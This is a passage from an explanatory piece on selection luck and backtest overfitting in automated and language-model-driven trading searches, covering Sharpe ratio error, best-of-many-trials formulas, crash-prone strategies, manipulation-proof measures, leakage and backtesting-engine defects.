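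As checks, Ang and colleagues averaged over five runs and logged every change with the agent's reason for it. But the final test may not have been independent. They say the agent chose settings using a log that includes "multiple test metrics", though their example refers to validation. If those metrics came from the test data, the search had already used the data meant for evaluating its results.

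*AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write formulas that rank stocks by expected return, then select a subset of the formulas, then choose and tune the model that combines them. In each round, the language model can improve an earlier idea, combine several, start afresh or stop.

In the last two stages, the system maximises a sum of eight metrics. Four measure how well predictions correlate with returns. The other four are the annual return above the market index after costs, the information ratio (the average return above the index divided by its standard deviation), the largest fall, and the annual return divided by that fall. To make the metrics comparable, the system subtracts each one's average over earlier candidates and divides by its standard deviation. The weights therefore shift as the search goes on, and a third candidate can reverse the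 ranking of two others. In the first stage, the language model weighs the metrics itself, without a formula.

A budget limits the number of candidates, but Li and colleagues don't state its size. In their case study, the first stage produced a library of 91 formulas, and the second stage kept 89 of them. The search must therefore have tried at least 91 formulas, plus an unstated number of subsets and model settings.

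Li and colleagues separate their data much more carefully than was done in TS-Agent. Their agent gets its feedback from a design window, June 2021 to June 2023, and the held-out window runs from June 2023 to May 2026. They say that earlier agents had received feedback from the same period used for their final results. They also found two errors in the evaluation code they inherited, one of which let future data into the feedback. They fixed both errors and reran two earlier agents, AlphaAgent and QuantaAlpha, on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Both agents trailed the index after costs in all four settings tested.

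AutoScientist-Quant beat the index in all four, by 1.8% to 3.5% a year, averaged over three runs. Its best information ratio was 0.50. Over about three years this gives a t-statistic of roughly 0.9, well below the usual threshold of 2, and averaging over runs doesn't help much because every run was tested on the same market. Li and colleagues report no correction for the number of trials. The search did not use the held-out years, so it could not tune to them, but the researchers could see them, and their case study plots the held-out return after each round.

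## How high a Sharpe ratio will a search find when no model has skill?

A search that tries 100 unrelated models on five years of prices will, on average, find one with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, even if none of the models can predict anything. This is selection luck, the luck that comes from picking the best of many scores. Its size depends mainly on the error in a single Sharpe ratio and the number of models compared, so a user can estimate it before running the search.

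### The error in one Sharpe ratio

The rough rule for the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, one divided by the square root of the number of years, is easiest to derive for a model with no skill. Suppose its daily returns average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of σ. Over any particular T days, the average return won't be exactly zero. If the days are independent, its standard error is σ ÷ √T. The daily Sharpe ratio divides the average return by σ, so the ratio has a standard error of 1 ÷ √T, however volatile the model is. Annualising multiplies this by √252, and Y years contain 252 × Y trading days:

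standard error of the annualised ratio = √252 ÷ √(252 × Y) = 1 ÷ √Y

Lo's more general formula allows for a true ratio other than zero, but with daily data a true ratio of 1 raises the standard error by only 0.1%.

After five years the standard error is 0.45, so about two-thirds of models with no skill will have a ratio between −0.45 and 0.45, and only 1.3% will have one above 1.0. A ratio of 1.0 would therefore be fairly good evidence of skill if the user had tried only one model.

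### The best of many trials

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average value of the best of N ratios when the true ratio is always zero. It assumes that the trials are independent and that the estimated ratios follow a normal distribution:

expected best ≈ (1 ÷ √Y) × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(e × N))]

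Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The function z(p) gives the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. For example, z(0.99) is about 2.33.

With 100 trials, the first position in the formula is z(0.99), or 2.33. Each trial has a 1% chance of exceeding it, so on average one trial does. The second position is z(1 − 1/272), or 2.68, which an average of only 0.37 trials exceed. The formula takes a weighted average of the two, 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The weights come from extreme-value theory. The highest of many normal draws roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean lies 57.7% of the way from the first position to the second. Multiplying by 1 ÷ √Y converts the result from standard errors into an annualised Sharpe ratio, which for five years is 2.53 × 0.447 = 1.13.

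| Independent trials | Expected best, 1 year | 5 years | 20 years | Years of data needed to bring it down to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 60 |

The approximation is slightly too high for small searches (the exact one-year figure for ten trials is 1.54) and improves as N grows. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) uses the same idea to correct the winning model's score.

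These are averages, and a particular search could find a higher or lower ratio. With 100 trials over five years, the best ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.2 and a 72% chance of exceeding 1.0.

The expected best ratio rises with the number of trials, but each tenfold increase adds less. Over five years of data, going from 10 trials to 100 adds 0.43, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.27. Raising the expected best to 2.0 would take nearly 150,000 independent trials. If no model has skill, a search of 100 trials has about a one in 2,600 chance of finding a ratio of 2.0 or higher over five years, so selection luck is an unlikely explanation for such a result. The model might have real skill, but leakage or missing trading costs could also explain the ratio, so both are worth checking.

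The table also assumes that a model with no skill earns the risk-free rate on average. Models that mostly buy will earn whatever the market earned. For example, passive holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 in the years used to test *DeePM*, so a search among buying strategies would have started from roughly that level. Trading costs lower the starting level, because a model with no skill that trades often will lose money on average.

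### When the trials resemble one another

The candidates in a real search are rarely independent. Two random forests that differ by ten trees will make nearly the same trades, so trying the second adds very little to the highest Sharpe ratio the search can expect to find by luck.

Suppose every pair of estimated ratios has the same correlation, ρ. Each ratio is then the sum of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The shared part doesn't affect the ranking. The standard error of the model's own part is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole ratio, so the expected best ratio is multiplied by the same factor. For 1,000 trials over five years, it falls from 1.46 to 1.03 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 0.46 if it is 0.9. The last figure is about what four independent trials would give.

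But the shared part is still luck. At a correlation of 0.9, its standard error is 0.42, so five unusually favourable years could raise the scores of all 1,000 models together. Counting the trials correctly doesn't protect the user against this.

Bailey and colleagues ran a search with overlapping trials on a random walk, a price series in which past prices contain no information about future moves. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, and looked for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule set the day of the month to enter the market, the number of days to stay in, the loss that would trigger an early exit, and whether to buy or sell short. They tried 8,800 combinations, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test designed for a single strategy gave a probability of less than 1% that this rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

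If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would have predicted a best ratio of about 1.92. The actual best was 1.27, which is what about 100 independent trials would produce on average. A single simulation can't establish the effective number of independent trials precisely, but it was plausibly far below 8,800, because a rule that enters on day 11 and stays for four days shares most of its returns with one that enters the same day and stays for five.

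In the earlier example, 50 models are each scored after each of 200 training rounds. The expected best Sharpe ratio over five years is 1.02 if we count only the finished models as trials and 1.73 if we count all 10,000 scores. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, and even that may be too high if the 50 models resemble one another. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of returns.

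### Why more data helps slowly

Halving the standard error takes four times as many years of data. With 100 trials, extending the data from five years to ten lowers the expected best Sharpe ratio only from 1.13 to 0.80. Bailey and colleagues solve the formula for the shortest backtest that keeps the expected best at or below a chosen value. If that value is 1.0, two years of data allow only 7 independent trials and five years allow 45, a number of trials that an AutoML search can run in an afternoon.

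Using hourly prices instead of daily ones does not reduce the standard error of a skill-less model's annualised Sharpe ratio, because the number of returns per year cancels out. Hourly data make the measured volatility more precise, but most of the uncertainty is in the average return, which depends on the strategy's total gain or loss over the whole period.

Adding more stocks doesn't reduce the standard error of a measured Sharpe ratio, which stays at about 0.45 over five years. A skilled model that trades 300 stocks may have a higher true ratio than one that trades 30, because more of the risk cancels out, and this would make its skill easier to detect. But models without skill are just as likely to score well by luck with 300 stocks as with 30.

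The only remedy within the formula is a longer history, but a user who goes back 26 years to control selection luck assumes that a pattern that old is still relevant.

### How far real strategies fell

If selection luck matters in practice, strategies should do worse after their designers have chosen them. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested this in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, using 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where the public could write and backtest strategies. They compared each backtest with at least six months of later data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

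This result is less damning than it sounds, because a low correlation is hard to avoid with so little later data. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is 1.4. Suppose the true ratios of the 888 strategies had a standard deviation of 0.5, and each author had run a single five-year backtest. Even without selection, the backtests would have explained only about 6% of the variation in the later ratios. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the figure would have been about 1%.

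The study also found that the more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between the backtest and the later result. This is better evidence of selection luck, since the formula predicts that more trials produce a luckier winner. It isn't conclusive, because authors may also have run more backtests when their original idea was poor and needed a lot of adjusting.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and sold to clients, each following fixed rules in one of five asset classes. The Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% between the backtest that came with each product and its live performance. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, for products from 15 banks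 and a live period between 2005 and 2015.

According to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the average backtest covered 10.7 years, which implies a standard error of about 0.31. If none of the strategies had any merit, a bank would have needed roughly 13,000 independent trials to reach a ratio of 1.20 by luck. But the live results suggest that a typical strategy had some merit. A bank would have needed only about 300 independent variants, each with a true ratio of 0.31, to get a backtest of 1.20. It seems a bank's research team could test that many, though nobody outside the banks knows how many variants they tried. Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report this number, and argue that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting without it.

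The more complex strategies in the study also fell further, which fits the same explanation because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust and so allows more trials. However, the 215 strategies came from a database of about 3,000, and the researchers could use only those with enough data. If banks had withdrawn products that failed early, the typical fall may have been larger than 73%.

When all the candidates have similar true ratios, selection luck adds a fixed amount to the winner's score rather than a fixed percentage. An allowance of 0.5 would remove half of a ratio of 1.0 but a quarter of a ratio of 2.0. Treating 73% as a standard discount for backtests would therefore be a mistake. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* makes the same objection to the 50% discount that investors customarily apply.

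### Luck and other causes of decline

A strategy can also disappoint because the market changed, other investors discovered the same pattern, or the backtest contained errors. An investor deciding whether to wait for a recovery needs to tell these causes apart.

If selection luck was responsible, the Sharpe ratio should fall as soon as the design window ends, and the fall should be larger after a longer search. Leakage and underestimated costs should also cause an immediate fall, but they can inflate the Sharpe ratio even when only one strategy was tried. If competitors have eliminated a pattern by trading on it, the decline should be more gradual and follow a period in which the strategy really worked. Running the strategy on data from before the design window is a useful check if the search never used those data. A fluke should fail there too, but a pattern that disappeared only recently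 should still be visible.

In the random-walk example, the monthly pattern arose by chance and could not be exploited, so competitors could not have traded it away. People who have lost money on a strategy may still prefer to believe that it used to work.

If a strategy did well only by luck, its later return should fall back to its true average and no lower. Bailey and colleagues describe an exception. If a strategy's cumulative profit tends to drift back towards a fixed level, the candidate with the highest profit at the end of the design window should fall the furthest. The winner will then lose money on average, and a more successful search will be followed by a larger loss. In their simulation, a candidate's profit took about 138 observations to move halfway back to its long-run level.

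Several causes are probably at work in trading systems based on language models. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that most earlier tests of such systems were very small. One system, FinMem, had been tested on five stocks over six months, and another, TradingAgents, on three stocks over three months. They re-ran FinMem on four stocks for the period from October 2022 to April 2023, in which it had done well. The table gives the Sharpe ratios:

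| Stock | FinMem, as first reported | Re-run with GPT-4o | Re-run with GPT-4o-mini | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | −0.97 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | 0.79 | −0.55 | 0.97 |

Seven of the eight re-runs scored lower than the original, and changed markets can't explain this because the dates were the same. The original study had not given its exact trading costs or risk-free rate, so Li, Kim and colleagues had to choose their own. The choice of language model clearly made a difference too, since swapping one model for a related one moved the ratio for Microsoft from 0.79 to −0.55. With swings that large, a user who tries several models and keeps the best result could easily be selecting a lucky one.

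When the researchers extended the test to 2004–2024, or as much of it as each stock's history allowed, FinMem's Sharpe ratio for Tesla was 0.64, about the same as the 0.63 for holding the stock. For Netflix it was 0.29, against 0.62 for holding. But Tesla and Netflix are questionable choices, because both are now well known to have risen a lot. Picking such stocks in hindsight raises the score of almost any strategy that buys them, even without a search over models.

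The researchers therefore ran another test with stocks chosen from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start of each period, including those that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen stocks, the average Sharpe ratio was −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for a second system, FinAgent, compared with 0.32 for buying and holding. With stocks that had recently risen, it was 0.03 for FinMem, 0.10 for FinAgent and 0.38 for buying and holding. The language models may have seen some of these years in their training data, but that would have improved their results.

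These figures are averages of separate ratios for each stock and period, so they can be misleading in the same way as ratios averaged over validation folds. For the stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent had a higher average annual return than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%) and a lower average volatility (30.6% against 37.4%). Subtracting the researchers' assumed 3% risk-free rate from each average return and dividing by the average volatility gives 0.36 for FinAgent and 0.18 for buying and holding, which reverses the order given by the averaged ratios. For the randomly chosen stocks, the same calculation still puts buying and holding ahead. The original claims look much too optimistic either way, but the evidence that FinAgent is worse than holding is less clear than it appears from the averaged ratios.

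Li, Kim and colleagues blame the earlier results on omitting failed companies, using information from the future, and testing repeatedly on the same data. Only repeated testing produces selection luck, and their experiments don't measure how much each problem contributed.

### The same effect outside finance

Searches outside trading also rank models by noisy scores. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often this leads a search to choose a worse model than one it had already found.

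At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the leader's error on new data minus the lowest such error of any leader so far. Suppose the default setting has an error of 20% on new data, a later leader has 15%, and the final leader has 17%. The search has overtuned by two percentage points. Its best gain over the default was five points, so it has lost 40% of that gain. A search that loses more than 100% of its best gain ends with a setting worse than the default.

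The researchers reanalysed seven public collections of tuning results, in which every setting had a validation score and a score on separate test data. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In about 70% of runs, the search lost less than a tenth of its gain. But in about 10%, it finished with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried.

These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small gain would make the fraction meaningless. They therefore describe only searches that had found a worthwhile improvement. Results varied widely between collections. FCNet showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended up worse than where they began.

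Schneider and colleagues examined what affected the odds of overtuning in 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, all on yes-or-no prediction tasks. The odds were roughly half as high with 5,000 rows of data as with 500. Flexible models were more susceptible, and the odds for CatBoost were about five times those for a simple linear model. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off, much as the expected best Sharpe ratio grows more slowly as trials are added. Averaging the score over several splits of the data reduced overtuning.

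The choice of search method made less difference. In a comparison limited to 250 trials, Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but it lost less when it did. One of the two Bayesian methods also chose settings that were slightly better on the test data.

Reusing test data doesn't always cause much harm. A 2019 study by Roelofs and co-authors, which Schneider and colleagues cite, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a shared test set. Five years of daily returns are a much noisier basis for choosing a model than a large test set of independent cases, so a financial search probably has more in common with the small datasets in the tuning study. None of the seven collections includes a direct test of this.

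Overtuning also differs from an inflated score, because the winner's validation score can be far too optimistic even when the winner is the best model available. If 100 trading models all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, a search that picks the luckiest has not overtuned, because every other choice would have been just as bad. An investor would still be wrong to trust the ratio of 1.13 and put money into any of them.

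## Which models raise the score without serving the investor?

Over five years, the best of 1,000 independent models without skill has an average Sharpe ratio of 1.46, and luck alone would almost never raise it to 5. Some strategies can score above 5 even though they lose money on average, because the ratio or the backtest leaves out something that matters to the investor. The search will pick such a strategy if it has the highest score among the candidates, even if nobody designed it on purpose.

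### Rare crashes

Suppose a strategy usually earns 1% a month, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60% instead. Its expected return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60%, or −0.22% a month. A five-year backtest has a 0.98⁶⁰ chance, about 30%, of containing no crash. Such a backtest shows only the steady gains, so its annualised Sharpe ratio is (1 ÷ 0.5) × √12, or 6.9. The strategy's true ratio is about −0.09.

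A single crash in the five years brings the measured ratio down to about zero, and with compounding the investor loses 28%. The score depends almost entirely on whether a crash falls in the design window. If a search tries ten such strategies and their crashes are unrelated, there is a 97% chance that at least one has no crash in its record. If they all crash in the same market panics, that chance stays at 30%, but all ten look excellent when no panic occurs. A strategy with no crash in its record would easily outscore a sound strategy with a true ratio of 1.

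Correcting for the number of trials doesn't solve this. Over five years, a ratio of 6.9 gives a t-statistic of about 15, which no realistic number of trials would produce by ordinary luck. The usual standard error assumes that the returns in the sample are typical of the strategy, but this sample is missing the most important return, a crash. The user would need more than 12 years of data for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

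Selling options produces this pattern of returns. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall. The seller collects a premium and pays out if the market drops far enough. Lo illustrated the danger with an imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold puts. According to the blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999 without a losing year, while holding the S&P 500 would have produced $367 million.

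Selling options isn't always a bad investment, since the premium may be fair compensation for the risk. According to *Option Strategies*, the economists Coval and Shumway found that selling straddles on the S&P 500 earned an average of 3.15% a week, with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.19, more than double the historical ratio for shares. But an investor can't tell from that ratio alone how much of the return is compensation for losses still to come.

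Unusually large gains also lower the ratio, and option sellers can avoid those too. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined analysts who always knew which half of the companies in an industry would do better over the next year, bought that half and sold the other half short. On American data from 1981 to 1999, this typically earned about 64% a year and never had a losing year. But the gains varied so much that a fund spreading its money across all the industries would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, compared with 6.9 for the crash-prone strategy with a clean record.

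An investor can give up the largest gains by selling call options, which give their buyer the right to buy at a fixed price. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out how much this would help someone who holds an index with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, when the risk-free rate is 5%. They priced the options with a standard formula, so the seller gets no bargain and needs no skill:

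| Portfolio, held for one year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.631 |
| Index, with 0.84 calls sold per unit | 0.731 |
| Index, with 0.77 calls and 2.58 puts sold per unit | 0.743 |
| Highest possible with any mix of options | 0.748 |

The portfolio with both kinds of option keeps only about a quarter of any index gain beyond 12%. If the index falls by more than 12%, the portfolio loses about 3.6 percentage points for each further point of decline, and a 37% fall wipes it out. The increase in the Sharpe ratio is modest because the calculation includes large falls at their true frequency. A backtest that contained no such fall would show a larger increase.

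A search can find returns like these without trading options. A rule that sells a share once it has gained 1%, but holds losing shares until they recover, also tends to produce many small gains and an occasional large loss. If the search can adjust when to take profits and when to cut losses, it may find this rule just by comparing scores.

People sometimes do the same thing deliberately. Pratt School of Engineering's *Early Standings in FinTech Trading Competition* (2022) describes a student contest that ranked entrants by Sharpe ratio. One contestant tried to bring his volatility close to zero with small, likely daily gains, and warned that the strategy might fail badly. He spent nearly three weeks in the top two before a loss cut his ratio to 0.44. The leader, who used a similar strategy, still had a ratio of 16.78. But Maillard (2017) notes in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and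 the Cost of Tail Risk* that fund managers may take on the risk of rare, extreme losses without aiming to manipulate any measure.

### Too few trades

A strategy can also look steady because it has hardly traded. Suppose it makes three trades in a year of 250 trading days and gains 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1%. The average is 1.0% and the standard deviation is 0.1%, so the ratio per trade is 10. If the calculation includes the 247 days without a trade, the average falls to 0.012%, the standard deviation is 0.109%, and the ratio is 0.11 per day.

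The choice matters when the search compares strategies that trade at different rates. The second strategy here makes 100 trades on separate days, with an average gain of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 1%:

| Strategy | Total gain | Ratio per trade | Ratio per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trades | 3% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 trades | 20% | 0.2 | 0.125 |

Ranked by trade, the strategy that earned 3% comes out far ahead. Ranked by day, it falls slightly behind.

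Luck can easily produce a very high ratio when a model makes only a few trades. If a model has no skill and its gains and losses follow a normal distribution around zero, three trades will give a ratio of 10 or more about once in 600 attempts. A search of 1,000 independent models like this, each making three trades, would have an 81% chance of finding at least one with a ratio that high.

Daily returns give a more sensible ratio but add no information about the strategy. The three trades still give an annualised ratio of about 1.7, and one more trade with a 3% loss would have erased the year's profit. A minimum number of trades, like the target in Freqtrade's template, is a more direct remedy.

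### Smoothed and stale prices

Some assets trade so rarely that they have no current market price, and their owners report an old price or an estimate. The reported value then moves more smoothly than the true one. Suppose true monthly returns are independent, and each month's reported return is the average of the true returns for that month and the month before. The long-run average return is the same, but good and bad months partly cancel, so the standard deviation falls by 29% and the Sharpe ratio rises by 41%. Averaging over three months would raise it by 73%.

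This smoothing makes returns in neighbouring months resemble each other, a pattern called autocorrelation. It has little effect on annual returns, so most of the overstatement comes from multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to annualise it. Lo found that autocorrelation could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%, and that allowing for it could change the ranking of funds dramatically.

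Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, examined 908 hedge funds and concluded that rarely traded assets were the most likely cause of serial correlation in returns. They argue that if a manager could really predict next month's return from this month's, the manager would trade on the prediction until the pattern disappeared. A pattern that survives probably reflects prices at which nobody can trade. Managers may smooth returns deliberately, but the pattern can also come from brokers' smoothed quotes or prices extrapolated from earlier trades. After correcting for it, they found some of the most successful types of fund considerably less attractive.

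Stale prices can also make a model appear to predict the market. Suppose share A last trades at 2 p.m., share B last trades at 4 p.m., and good news for both arrives at 3 p.m. B's closing price reflects the news that day, but A's doesn't until the next. A model can learn to buy A whenever B has risen, and the backtest will show a profit. But that profit depends on buying A at the 2 p.m. price after the news is out. Getmansky and colleagues describe this mismatch as a well-known source of false autocorrelation. A search that includes rarely traded shares will tend to favour them because the mismatch is largest there.

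### Changing the risk after a lucky start

Because the Sharpe ratio covers a whole period, a manager can raise it by adjusting risk in response to earlier results. For example, an investment with an expected return of 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate and a standard deviation of 2% might, by luck, average 2% a month over its first six months. If the manager changes nothing and the next six months go as expected, the ratio for the year is 2.03, by the formula in Goetzmann and colleagues' 2002 paper. Halving the position for those six months raises the ratio to 2.16, because the standard deviation falls by a larger proportion than the average return. But it also cuts the investor's expected gain over the second half of the year from 3% to 1.5%.

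After a bad start, the ratio instead rewards a larger position. If the first six months averaged −1%, keeping the same position would give a ratio of −0.41 for the year, while a position five times as large would give 0.35. Cvitanić and Lazrak found the same pattern in their theoretical study.

An automated search can arrive at such a tactic without any theory. Some of its candidate models might stop trading for the rest of the year after a certain gain. By trying many thresholds for that gain on past data, the search can find one that happened to stop trading just after the best months.

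Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading costs are high. They proposed a measure that resists it. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

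Θ = [1 ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt)] × ln(average of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ))

Here r is the return in each period, f is the risk-free rate for that period, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ represents how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. The score is an annual rate, so 5% means that the record is worth as much to this investor as a riskless investment that pays 5% a year more than the risk-free rate.

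With ρ = 3, the formula raises each period's growth to the power −2. A 60% loss then contributes 6.25 to the average, compared with 0.98 for a 1% gain, so large losses heavily influence the score. Each period also enters the average separately, which removes the incentive the Sharpe ratio creates for a manager to change risk after a lucky start. The measure meets several conditions that Rácz lists, and the most important here is that investors without special information can't raise their expected score by moving away from the benchmark.

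The table applies the measure to the crash-prone strategy, with ρ = 3 and a risk-free rate of zero. The index fund earns 8% a year with a standard deviation of 16%.

| Record | Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-prone strategy, no crash in five years | 6.9 | 12% a year |
| Crash-prone strategy, one crash in five years | 0.0 | −40% a year |
| Index fund | 0.5 | 4% a year |

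When the data include the crash, the measure penalises it much more heavily than the Sharpe ratio does. But when the crash is missing, the losing strategy still ranks above the index fund. The guarantee applies to an uninformed investor's expected score, which accounts for every possible outcome. A search ranks candidates by the scores they happened to get, so it can still choose a strategy that was merely lucky.

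The measure also doesn't prevent smoothing. Its formula implies that managers can improve their score by reporting averaged-out returns, although Rácz writes that they can't. Suppose a fund gains 10% in one month and loses 8% in the next, for a total gain of 1.2%. With ρ = 3, its score is −2.4% a year. If it reports the same total gain spread evenly over the two months, its score is 7.2%.

Rácz also describes a warning sign called the doubt ratio, which Brown and co-authors proposed in 2010. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one, and a very high value suggests that the returns are implausibly steady. In their sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had doubt ratios above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those. The index fund in the table has a doubt ratio of about 7, while the crash-prone strategy with a clean record has one of about 800.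 The doubt ratio would flag that strategy, but smoothing or exceptional skill can also produce a high value.

### Mistakes in the backtest

These problems can arise even when the backtest accurately records what a trader would have earned. If it doesn't, the search will also favour the strategies whose scores gain most from the errors, so the winner's score will be too high even if the errors roughly cancel on average across all candidates.

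Leakage is the most obvious example. A database might date a company's accounts to the end of the quarter, although the company published them weeks later. Or the user might rescale the data using an average over all the years, including future ones. Even a small leak can raise the score a lot. If a leak revealed the next day's direction on only one day in ten, and all moves were the same size, a model with no other skill would be right 55% of the time and have an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 1.6.

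When a backtest leaks future data, Bayesian and evolutionary searches worsen the problem by trying more candidates that exploit the leak. Testing the winner on a held-out window may not reveal it. If the same faulty code prepares the held-out data, the model will do well there too, whereas an advantage due to ordinary selection luck would usually disappear. A researcher may therefore deliberately plant a strategy with look-ahead to check whether the safeguards reject it.

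Many price databases leave out firms that went bankrupt or otherwise left the stock market, which produces survivorship bias. Suppose 100 shares have each fallen by half. Over the next year, 75 of them gain 30% and 25 become worthless, so buying equal amounts of all of them would lose 2.5%. In a database without the failures, the same purchase appears to gain 30%. A search on those data will favour models that buy companies in trouble, because the worst of those trades are missing from the data.

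Leaving out trading costs favours strategies that trade often, as it did for the network that Lim and colleagues trained on the Sharpe ratio. A backtest may also assume trades at prices that no one would have offered. For example, if buyers keep bidding 99.95 for a share and sellers keep asking 100.05, the closing price is either 99.95 or 100.05, depending on the last trade. In a backtest that uses closing prices, a model makes 0.10% each time it buys after a close of 99.95 and sells after one of 100.05, so a candidate looks better the more often it does this. A real trader who wants to trade at once buys at 100.05 and sells at 99.95, losing 0.10% per round trip.

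### The same strategy in different software

A user might try to avoid such errors by using an established backtesting engine, which simulates the trades and adds up the returns. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five engines, including one they wrote themselves. They used 2020 to 2024 prices for 180 companies in the S&P 500, divided into 30 groups of six. Trading costs ranged from zero to 0.60% of the value traded.

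The table shows the largest difference between any two engines for some of the strategies, averaged over the 30 groups. The differences are relative, so a difference of 3.71% could mean total returns of 50% and about 51.9%.

| Strategy | Trading cost | Largest difference in total return |
|---|---|---|
| Switch daily between two shares | 0% | 0% |
| Hold equal amounts, rebalanced monthly | 0.18% | 0.18% |
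| Hold two shares picked by a random forest | 0.18% | 0.49% |
| Put 95% of the money in one share at a time | 0.60% | 2.16% |
| Replace the whole portfolio monthly | 0.18% | 3.61% |
| Replace the whole portfolio monthly, at double the cost | 0.36% | 3.71% |

For 12 of the 15 strategies, the largest difference was below 0.5%. Much of it arose because some engines recorded the starting value before paying for the first purchases and others recorded it afterwards. Yin and colleagues attribute all the remaining differences to how the engines handle costs, because the engines gave identical results when trading was free. But they tested only one strategy without costs, so this conclusion is less secure than they suggest.

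The paper also estimates that the 3.71% difference represents an uncertainty of about $37 million a year for a $1 billion portfolio. This treats a relative difference in five-year total return as a difference in annual return. The paper reports that total returns for that strategy differ by up to 1.04 percentage points across the engines. On $1 billion, that is about $10 million over the five years, or $2 million a year.

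The choice of engine never changed the sign of a Sharpe ratio. For the one strategy with a negative average ratio, the five values ran from −0.1225 to −0.1151, a tiny gap compared with the standard error of about 0.45 for any Sharpe ratio over five years. Once the engines are set up correctly, selection luck is a far larger problem than the choice between them.

Backtesting engines can be difficult to set up correctly. Yin and colleagues found seven defects in three engines while preparing a comparison. By default, the popular library Backtrader divides the user's commission rate by 100, so a user who enters 0.0018, meaning 0.18%, pays only 0.0018% in the simulation. For a strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every day, the true commissions would add up to about 91% of its capital over a year, but the backtest would deduct less than 1%. A search using this setting would barely penalise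 rapid trading, and the program would give no error message.

Backtrader also rejected some purchases because it had not yet processed the sales that would pay for them. Before the researchers fixed both problems, its result for the strategy with no trading costs differed by 97% from those of the other engines. The rejected purchases must have caused this gap, because a hundredth of a zero commission is still zero, but the researchers present its disappearance as confirmation of both fixes. Another engine, NautilusTrader, processed 62 of the 1,258 trading days and then stopped without a warning. A search could therefore give a high score to a strategy whose losses began after those 62 days.

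Keeping only companies with complete price histories is a common source of survivorship bias, because companies that failed or left the market have incomplete histories. Yin and colleagues selected companies this way and say that it removes concerns about the bias. The bias matters little when comparing engines that all use the same prices, but it would matter a great deal in a search.

### When trading changes the market

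Even an accurate backtest or a test on a held-out window leaves out the effect of the investor's own orders on the price. Suppose a real pattern earns 0.10% per trade for a very small order, and each $1 million in the order worsens the price by 0.01%. An order of $1 million then makes $900, and one of $5 million makes $2,500. At $10 million the profit is zero, and at $20 million the investor loses $20,000. A backtest that ignores price impact gives the same Sharpe ratio for all four order sizes.

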